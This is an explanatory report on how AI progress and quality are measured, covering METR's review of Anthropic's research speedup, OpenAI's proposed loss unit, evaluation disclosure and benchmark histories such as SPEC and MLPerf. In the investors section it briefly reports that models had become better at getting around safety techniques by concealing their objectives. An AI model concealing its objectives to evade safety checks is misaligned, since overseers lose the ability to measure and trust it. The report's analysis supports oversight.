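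Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help competitors and could speed up the whole industry. But readers cannot check some of METR's most important claims. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

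Anthropic's August risk report shows how much detail can be lost between a private report and its public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

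The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. As Cotra explains, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes the company already has.

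The public data cannot settle this, because METR's central estimate is very close to the threshold and the choice of baseline could put it above. If AI was already adding 10% to Anthropic's speed between March 2024 and October 2025, an estimate of 1.9 times that speed is 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09, times the speed without AI. Tadepalli's argument makes it less likely that the threshold has been reached, because more of the increase would then be due to computing power.

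In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's proposed unit

OpenAI proposed a different measure on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents data on how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the results.

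A large language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Testers can then give it new text and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss with natural logarithms is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower loss.

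overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures:

| Model or level | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. This gain looks small compared with the difference in what the models can do, so interpreting the loss requires other tests.

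In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one. However, the faster rate is based on only a few months of data.

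Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no harness or grader, and a model cannot improve its loss by reasoning for longer. It also captures gains in efficiency, so a company cannot hide progress by training a better model with the same computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

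Comparing losses between companies is harder. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model's loss depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one tokenizer divides the text into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.96. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.24 for both, so companies could remove the tokenizer's effect fairly easily.

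The test data is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which its rivals cannot see. Its models may have learned the company's coding habits from similar files, which would give them an advantage over a rival's equally good model. A common test would need private text that no company had trained on, and that text should include more than code. OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

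### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both charts. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main difficulty is that loss covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. This teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

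Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If the scores for GPT-4o and o3 are points on that index, the 22-point gap between them equals almost a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, even though the two models have almost the same loss.

The acceleration also appears at different times in Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's loss. The index's rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, and began falling quickly only in 2026. OpenAI's models improved throughout, but at first most of the gains came after pretraining.

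According to Lorica, Anthropic worries about how companies would respond to a limit on pretraining. They would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods and then progress faster once the limit rose.

### The same year in two units

An invented company shows how the choice of unit can change the apparent speed. In the first year it improves its models mainly through reinforcement learning, and in the second mainly through pretraining:

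| | First year | Second year | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.90 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.74 | seven times as fast |
| Capability index | 130 to 145 | 145 to 160 | none |

Progress accelerated dramatically in the second year when measured by loss but continued at the first year's pace when measured by the index, and both sets of figures are correct.

Suppose the company has promised to stop and check its safeguards when its loss reaches 0.80. If the loss falls steadily, the company will work through the first year and stop about seven months into the second. If it has instead promised to stop after gaining 10 index points in any year, it will stop eight months into each year. A company that expects most of its gains to come from reinforcement learning will find the loss limit easier to accept, while one that relies on pretraining may prefer the index limit.

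The sevenfold increase at OpenAI and the 1.9-fold increase at Anthropic are in different units, so they do not show that OpenAI has sped up more.

### When to slow down

By 8 December the companies had still not agreed on a unit of measurement or on when to slow down, as AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported.

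Pachocki proposes a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes companies will agree on these limits and sees the discussion as a way to advance the safety standards they promised to establish in an accord with the White House.

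Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's policy addresses it more directly than a loss limit does. The threshold depends on how fast models are improving and on how much of the increase is due to AI. OpenAI's limits depend on how good a model has become, whatever the cause.

Each approach can miss progress that the other would detect. A company improving steadily at 1.8 times its old pace would never reach Anthropic's threshold, however powerful its models became, but it would eventually reach a loss limit if its pretraining kept improving. A company whose AI had doubled the speed of its research could still be far from the next loss limit, especially if most of its gains came from reinforcement learning. To settle the dispute, the companies would therefore have to agree on how to measure both loss and AI's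 contribution to research. Much of the best evidence on AI's contribution is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

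## What consumers, businesses and investors can use

OpenAI and Anthropic can check their own data while they argue about a unit of measurement, but people who use AI products or buy shares in the companies that make them have to judge without that data. If users and investors cannot tell a good product from a bad one, companies have less reason to make good ones.

### Why careful sellers need a credible grade

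The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of second-hand cars. (A lemon is a bad car.) The seller knows whether a car is good but the buyer does not, so buyers offer a price between the value of a good car and that of a bad one. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars. The cars still for sale are worse on average, so buyers offer even less and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, nobody sells good cars.

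In an invented example, several companies sell AI assistants to small firms. A carefully tested assistant is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $50 to supply. A carelessly tested one makes more mistakes, so it is worth only $60, and it costs $40 to supply. Half the sellers test carefully, and all can charge as much as customers will pay.

Customers who can't tell the products apart will pay the average value, $80. A careful seller then earns $30 and a careless one $40, so each careful seller could gain $10 by cutting its testing. If every careful seller did this, customers would come to expect careless products and pay only $60, and every seller would earn $20. If products carried a grade that was always right, careful sellers could charge $100 and earn $50.

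Real grades are sometimes wrong. Suppose a grade is right 80% of the time, so that 80% of careful products and 20% of careless ones get a high mark. A product with a high mark then has an 80% chance of being careful, and customers will pay 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $60 = $92 for it. By the same reasoning, they will pay $68 for a product with a low mark. A careful seller therefore receives $92 four times in five and $68 otherwise, an average of $87.20.

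| How often the grade is right | Careful seller: average price | Careful seller: profit | Careless seller: average price | Careless seller: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grade | $80.00 | $30.00 | $80.00 | $40.00 |
| 70% | $83.20 | $33.20 | $76.80 | $36.80 |
| 80% | $87.20 | $37.20 | $72.80 | $32.80 |
| Always | $100.00 | $50.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 |

With these numbers, being careful is more profitable than being careless only if the grade is right more than 75% of the time. A grade that is right 70% of the time still reduces the reward for carelessness from $10 to $3.60.

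Buyers can learn some things without a grade. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names help, and anyone can try a chatbot for a few days and cancel. But a trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a customer who has 100 conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing that happen. A grade does little about harm to other people, because few customers would pay more for a model that is harder for a stranger to misuse. That kind of safety depends on laws or agreements between companies.

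### Consumers

In 2023, when Google backed the project that became AILuminate, Sinha and Croak hoped that standard safety scores would eventually inform users and purchasers. A consumer has to decide which chatbot to use, whether to let a child use it, and how far to trust it about an illness or a debt. Most people won't read a 200-page system card first, so they need a few grades for the product they use, such as grades for accuracy, safety and privacy.

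AILuminate comes closest to a consumer grade, but many of the models it grades by name are no longer sold, and its grades don't show whether medical or legal advice is correct. A company can also replace the model behind an app without renaming the app. A consumer grade should therefore be dated and should expire when the company makes a major change to the product.

The grade also shouldn't change when the product hasn't. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 10.5% of prompts, and the limit for the better of two grades is 10%. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the chatbot would get the better grade about three times in ten. If the tester used new prompts every year, the grade could change by chance. The tester could prevent most of these changes by changing a grade only when the new score is at least two standard errors past the limit.

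### Businesses

A business has to decide which AI system to use for a job and how much of the system's work people should check. In a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, the most common measures of success with AI were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%), according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. No public benchmark can measure either for a particular company, because both depend on what mistakes cost that company.

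Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month. System A costs 10 cents per invoice and gets 95% right, while system B costs 50 cents and gets 98% right. If a mistake costs $5 to fix, A costs $3,500 a month in total and B costs $6,000. If a mistake costs $50, A costs $26,000 and B costs $15,000. B is cheaper overall once a mistake costs more than about $13 to fix.

This calculation assumes the company notices every mistake. A wrong total that stops a payment is a nuisance, but one that looks plausible may go unnoticed until an audit. Most benchmarks count both as failures, so a buyer can't tell from the score how many would be easy to catch.

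The best remedy is to test the systems on the company's own invoices. If a system gets all of 300 randomly chosen invoices right, the company can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar ones, since a system with a 1% failure rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. Public scores are still useful for deciding which two or three systems to test.

Public scores are less helpful when a business can't tell what was tested. Companies often buy models through cloud providers, and the same model can give different results on different providers' systems, according to *Every Eval Ever*, the project to collect test results in one format. IBM Research reports that only 2% of the results in the collection identify the platform that served the model. The researchers also ran models in different harnesses and found that the choice of harness significantly affected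 cost without necessarily improving performance. A published cost per task is therefore a poor guide for a company that will use another harness.

A business can make disclosure a condition of purchase, for instance by requiring the supplier to name the exact version, platform and settings behind every score in its offer. Large buyers, including governments, have the most power to insist on this. A certificate can replace this disclosure only if it covers the product's performance. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies and procedures, so a certified supplier may still sell a model that reads invoices poorly.

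### Insurers

An insurer that covers a company's AI mistakes needs to know how often they happen and how much they cost. There is little public evidence that insurers use shared test scores to set premiums. Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026) describes a tool that identifies AI technologies on companies' websites. The tool can help an insurer find out whether a client uses AI, but not how reliable that AI is.

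Such a tool might still help with the problem of many clients depending on the same model, which test scores do not address. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI failure. Its expected loss is $1 million. If the clients' failures are independent, it will almost never have to pay for more than a few of them in one year. If they all use the same model and one fault affects everyone, the expected loss is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $100 million.

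Better measurement may not be enough for the largest risks. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

### Investors

Investors want to know whether a company's lead over its rivals will last and what could destroy its value. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were set aside for individual investors. Many of the people judging the company's prospects were therefore not professionals.

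Professional analysts use benchmarks. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, gave Anthropic a score of 9.0 for "moat durability", its ability to keep rivals from taking its customers. As evidence, PitchBook cited Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 (69.2% to 58.6%) on SWE-bench Pro, which it called the benchmark "most correlated with real-world coding performance". But OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and changing the harness moved an earlier Claude model's score by 9.5 points, almost as much as the 10.6-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

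Besides that gap, the analysts cited independent tests under standardised conditions in which Opus 4.8 led, and wrote that "the moat is not the benchmark". They gave more weight to Claude Code, which by their figures had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. That weighting seems right, because a rival can beat a benchmark score in weeks, while customers who have built a tool into their work are slower to leave.

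*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The length is poor evidence of how dangerous the business is. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, including important omissions, so a company has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

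Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result". Investors who see steady safety scores in later reports will need to know whether the tests still work.

The filing also gives investors a reason to care about the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. If he is right about the plan, shareholders would want to compare how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they can't until the companies measure the speedup in a common unit.

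Investors also need figures that a company cannot easily inflate. Suppose a company's model scores 60 on an index this year. The company then improves its harness, which would have raised the same model's score to 66, and next year's model scores 70 with the new harness. The company can advertise a gain of 10 points, although the model accounts for only four of them. To prevent this, companies would have to report the same measures every year, even when the results look worse, and recalculate the old figures whenever the method changes.

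Even good information for shareholders may leave out harm to everyone else. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while the public could suffer much larger losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to the public and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Companies are still highly uncertain about the kind of risk estimates this prospectus would need, but they could already use it to report incidents and the results of outside tests.

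### Two formats for test results

Consumers, businesses and investors need different summaries, but testers could produce all of them from the same records if the records were complete. *Every Eval Ever* provides a format for such records. Contributors have converted about 230,000 results to it from 31 other formats, and these results cover 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results. One field shows whether the tester was the model's developer or an outsider. Another shows whether a higher score is better, since 0.31 may be a good result on a test of toxic language and a bad one on a test of coding. If a setting is unknown, it is marked as missing rather than filled in with a default. Contributors can correct a record but not quietly replace it. When two sources report different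 scores, as they did for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, the collection keeps both.

An optional file stores the model's answer to every question. With these files, an outsider can compare two models task by task, and a business can pick out the tasks that resemble its own work. Sharing results also saves money. IBM Research puts the cost of reproducing the collected scores at up to $370,000, without counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs, which cost far more. But coverage is uneven. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

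*Evaluation Cards*, introduced in June 2026, presents these records together with descriptions of the benchmarks. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For each result, the software checks whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. Researchers can see the names of any missing settings, while other readers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

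The first survey of these records found that 96.5% of the results were missing at least one basic setting. For tests of agents, the fields for the test's plan and limits were always empty. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers had filled in none.

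Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. That rate is worrying, but the 5% limit is the same for benchmarks of every size. On a 30-problem test, two runs of the same model would exceed it if one run solved just two more problems than the other.

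### What evaluators should disclose

Canada has published guidance on what a test report should contain, as part of a series by the network of state testing bodies also known as NAAIMES. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out five minimum disclosures. A buyer could use each of them:

| Disclosure | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended context of use | whether the test resembles the buyer's own situation |
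| Method | what the score measures and who or what did the grading |
| Model and settings | whether it is the product on offer |
| Uncertainty and limitations | whether a lead could be due to chance |
| Conflicts of interest | whether the tester gains from a good result |

For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the guidance gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If developers included such a range beside each score in their launch tables, buyers would avoid many false conclusions.

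Openness should be the default, but the guidance reserves the most sensitive details for trusted bodies and developers, as the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers do. Testers who keep a dataset secret should still explain how they made and checked it.

Past reports disclosed least about testers' conflicts of interest and access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered fully. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing, but the low ones mean that an insurer or investor could seldom judge how independent the tester was.

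### Whether a single number misleads

Critics of a common grade can point out that any single number combines qualities people value differently. A parent and a software firm need different things from a chatbot, and an average can hide a serious weakness in one category. Many readers will also ignore the error range and treat a small lead as real. *Evaluation Cards* avoids these problems by giving no letter grades, pass marks or rankings. It shows readers what is missing and lets them judge.

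This works for a regulator's staff, but a consumer with no common grade will still rely on some number, probably one a company chose for its advertising. In the earlier example, if every seller can find a test that makes its assistant look good, customers can't judge quality from a good result, and they go back to paying $80 for every assistant. A common grade that is right 80% of the time is better, because careful sellers then earn more than careless ones.

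A common grade can leave customers worse off than no grade if companies can game it cheaply. Suppose a careless seller can always get a high mark by spending $5 a month on training its assistant for the test. Customers who trust the grade will pay $92 for a product worth $60, whereas without a grade they would have paid only $80. The careless seller will earn $47, compared with $37.20 for a careful seller who doesn't game the grade. The organisation that runs the grade therefore has to make gaming more expensive than care, for example by hiding the questions, replacing them regularly and running surprise tests of the product on sale.

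A common grade can also come with more detail for those who want it. A consumer might see one letter, with a warning if the score in any category is well below it. A business could look at the category scores, costs and individual tasks, and an investor could follow the same scores over several years.

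## When rivals agree on one method

Customers benefit from a common grade only if companies accept one. Companies may agree that the market needs a common test but disagree about which one, and some may earn more with no test. Simple models of these two problems help explain how other industries agreed on a method and why AI companies mostly have not.

### Two companies and two tests

In an invented example, company A's models are best at long programming jobs and company B's are best at quick, cheap answers. Test X gives more weight to long jobs and test Y to cost. If both companies use the same test, customers trust the scores and buy more from both, though the company that the test favours gains more. If they use different tests, customers ignore the scores. The table shows the profits in millions of dollars:

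| | B uses test X | B uses test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses test X | A earns 3, B earns 2 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |
| A uses test Y | A earns 1, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 3 |

The two stable outcomes are for both companies to use X or for both to use Y, because a company that switched alone would see its profit fall to $1 million. The profits don't determine which test the companies will choose. If they have to choose without talking, each may choose its favourite and risk a mismatch. In the game's only other equilibrium, each company picks its favourite two-thirds of the time, so they choose the same test in only four cases out of nine. Each then earns $1.67 million on average, less than the $2 million it would earn by accepting its rival's test.

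Something else has to settle the choice. One test may already be well known, a large customer may insist on one of them, or one company may publish its results first and refuse to change. The companies can also agree to publish results from both tests, which costs more but gives customers more information.

Bargaining power also matters, because the company that needs a common test less gets to choose it. Suppose A is so famous that it earns $2.5 million even without a common test. It would rather have no common test than accept Y, so it always uses X, and B has to use X too or earn only $1 million.

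The companies might also settle on a third test so easy that both models get nearly full marks. If those scores impress customers enough for each company to earn $2.5 million, the easy test is also a stable outcome. It is a tempting compromise because neither company looks worse than the other, but customers don't learn which model is better.

### Who takes the test and who stays silent

A company may decline to take a common test. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that buyers can often work out the quality of a silent seller's product. They assumed that sellers can stay silent about quality but cannot lie about it, and that buyers are suspicious of silence.

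Suppose four firms sell products worth 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know these values but not which firm has which product. They pay a tested firm what its product is worth and every untested firm the average value of the untested products. If nobody takes the test, each firm gets 60.

If the test is free, firms 90 and 70 take it because they will get more than 60. The untested products are now worth 40 on average, so firm 50 takes the test too. That leaves only firm 30, and buyers know what its product is worth whether or not it takes the test. Economists call this process unravelling.

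If the test costs 15, firm 90 still takes it, since it keeps 75 after paying. The other three products are worth 50 on average, so firm 70 also takes the test and keeps 55. The last two are worth 40 on average, but firm 50 would keep only 35 after paying, so it stays silent, and so does firm 30.

| Firm | No test exists | Free test | Test costing 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| 70 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
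| 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 |

When the test costs 15, only firm 90 earns more than it would if the test did not exist. Firm 70 takes the test so that buyers don't mistake it for a weaker firm, but it would have preferred no test. If the four firms voted on whether to create the test, they would reject it three to one. Industries may therefore resist a test that would help their customers, even if most of their products are decent.

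The result depends on what buyers assume about untested products. If they kept paying 60 for any untested product, only firm 90 would pay for the test. If they assumed the worst and paid 30, firm 50 would also take the test, because it would net 35 instead of 30, and the buyers' assumption would be correct.

It also depends on the firms' size. Suppose the test costs $15,000, or $15 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers. A firm with an equally good product but only 200 customers would pay $75 per customer and keep $15 of its $90. It would do better to stay silent, and buyers who took its silence as a sign of poor quality would be wrong.

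### SPEC and TPC

In the 1980s computer makers chose their own speed tests, much as AI companies do now. Sellers of systems for processing bank transactions used a test called TP1, which inflated speeds by leaving out the network and the people using the system. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others proposed a better test, DebitCredit. It covered the whole system, reported the cost along with the speed, and required 95% of transactions to finish within a second. Shanley (1998) recounts in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that nobody supervised the test, so sellers dropped requirements that lowered their scores. Some sellers complained that their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

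In August 1988 Omri Serlin, a market researcher, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first test, TPC-A, was based on DebitCredit but less strict about speed, requiring 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds.

The members disagreed about the second test. Companies that sold servers and database software wanted it to leave out the network and terminals, because they considered such a test closer to what their customers bought. Opponents argued that leaving these out would make speeds look too high and costs too low. The TPC responded by publishing both tests. Companies later published about 300 results for TPC-A and 130 for the second test, TPC-B.

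After agreeing on a test, companies soon began to challenge each other's results. The TPC set up a process for hearing complaints and then adopted rules for advertising. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding an option to its database only to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley, writing for the TPC, thinks this defense had some merit. The TPC never ruled on the case, but it banned "benchmark specials", features that raise scores without helping customers. It also required a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Oracle withdrew its results in 1994 but remained a TPC member.

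The best TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley acknowledges that computers did not improve by that much in ordinary use. Part of the rise came from companies fixing faults that the test exposed and learning to run it to their advantage.

Four rival makers of high-performance computers (Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun) founded SPEC, now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, in the same year the TPC was founded. Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that computer makers had until then been "unable or unwilling" to agree on standard tests. Co-founder John Mashey recalled on SPEC's anniversary page that engineers were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks".

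SPEC's members chose the test programs together. In June 1989, engineers from seven companies spent a week trying to make 24 programs run on ten kinds of computer. According to *SPEC Bench-a-Thon*, a report from MIPS, they ended the week with 11 programs that ran on all ten kinds, and they posted no results. Not posting results probably made agreement easier, since a company that knows which programs favour its own machines has a reason to argue for them. But each company could still time the programs privately before SPEC chose the final ten programs.

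SPEC divided each program's running time on a reference machine by its time on the tested machine, then took the geometric mean of the ten ratios. This limits the effect of a trick that works on one program. If the trick makes that program ten times as fast and the others don't change, the geometric mean rises by a factor of 10^(1/10), or 26%. If the ten ratios were equal before the trick, their ordinary average would rise by 90%.

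Even so, special software made two of the ten programs run so fast that they distorted the overall score. In 1992 SPEC replaced the suite with 20 programs in two groups, and its members voted not to combine the groups' scores into one number. New versions followed in 1995, 1999, 2006 and 2017.

Companies kept trying to game the tests. Mashey's *gcc as benchmark?* (1995) described the "frenzied efforts" to crack them by writers of compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC rejected more than 2,600 published results because Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one of the test programs. A shared test needs someone who can withdraw results, even years after a company has advertised them.

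### MLPerf

MLPerf measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. Participants in its early meetings recall in *History* (Kanter, 2023) that it started with six or seven organisations, including Baidu, Google and Stanford. Nvidia joined in May 2018. The organisers shared the leadership among competitors. *ML Benchmark Design Challenges* (Mattson, 2019) lists chairs from Google, Nvidia, Intel, Facebook and Cerebras. It describes the first test for running trained models as a "minimum-viable-benchmark" meant to attract as many companies as possible.

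When AI companies compare models, they still have to decide whether to fix the set-up or let each company use its best. MLPerf does both, under rules that *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains in detail. In the "closed" division, every company must train a mathematically equivalent model and may change only a few settings. In the "open" division, a company may use a different model and training method, but the data and accuracy target stay the same. The results are labelled by division, so readers can tell which kind of comparison each one belongs to.

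MLPerf's training test measures how long a system takes to reach a set accuracy, because some ways of processing data faster produce a worse model. Companies repeat each test five or ten times, and MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs before averaging. Companies must submit their code, and others review each submission before publication. During the review, a company may copy a rival's training settings and resubmit, so a small company doesn't fall behind just because it couldn't afford a long search for the best settings.

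In the six months between MLPerf's first two rounds, the best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average of 1.3 times on the same hardware, even though several accuracy targets were higher in the second round. Mattson and colleagues attribute some of this to rule changes and better versions of the test programs, but believe that much of the improvement reached ordinary users through better software.

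Getting companies to take every test has been harder. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes a round in which only Nvidia submitted results for all the new models and scenarios. AMD skipped one of the models on which Nvidia did best, and Google's newest chips and Cerebras were absent. MLPerf also has an optional test of power use, but IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that only Lenovo submitted a measurement in one round, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

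Under the disclosure model, a company may stay away because it expects a poor result or because the test is too expensive for a company its size. Computer Architecture Today (2021) gives the second reason for small chip companies, whose engineers' time is often better spent on customers. A weak result can also do more harm than none. When the chip start-up Graphcore entered and did badly, ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Celebrates a Stunning Loss at MLPerf Training v1.0* predicted that this would discourage others. Buyers therefore can't assume that a chip with no published result is a bad one.

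### Euro NCAP

The British and Swedish governments started crash-rating cars without being asked to by manufacturers, and they chose seven popular small cars for the first round, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid a bad result by staying silent. In the first results, published in 1997, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars out of four. The Rover 100 got one star, and its maker withdrew it from sale a few months later, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation.

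Leading manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that four stars were "impossible", according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four stars. The results sheet from Euro NCAP (1997) shows that it was the only one of 13 family cars to do so. Volvo's success made it much harder for other manufacturers to blame the tests, and gave Volvo a reason to defend them.

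The European Commission's road-safety site describes how carmakers came to support the programme. Renault and others began advertising their star ratings, and in 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five stars. At the programme's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive praised it for changing what consumers look for in a car.

The Commission also reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Other factors could explain some of this difference, for instance if the unrated cars were older. But pedestrian protection hardly improved. Only one car had four stars for it when the Commission wrote, and fewer than 7% had three. Drivers, like AI customers, are more willing to pay for their own safety than for other people's, and the Commission expected progress only once new legislation came into force.

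### Accounting rules and audits

Investors can't easily compare companies that each calculate profit in their own way, and readers of AI scores have the same problem. After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts certified by independent accountants. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave it power over accounting methods. The SEC has left most of the detailed rules to private bodies, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board has set them since 1973.

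Companies still fought rules that made them look worse. In 1993 the board proposed that they count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced the reported profits of many technology firms. The firms lobbied Congress, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the plan, and the board gave way. It did not require the change until 2004. The options cost shareholders the same under either rule, but the old rule let companies report higher profits for another decade.

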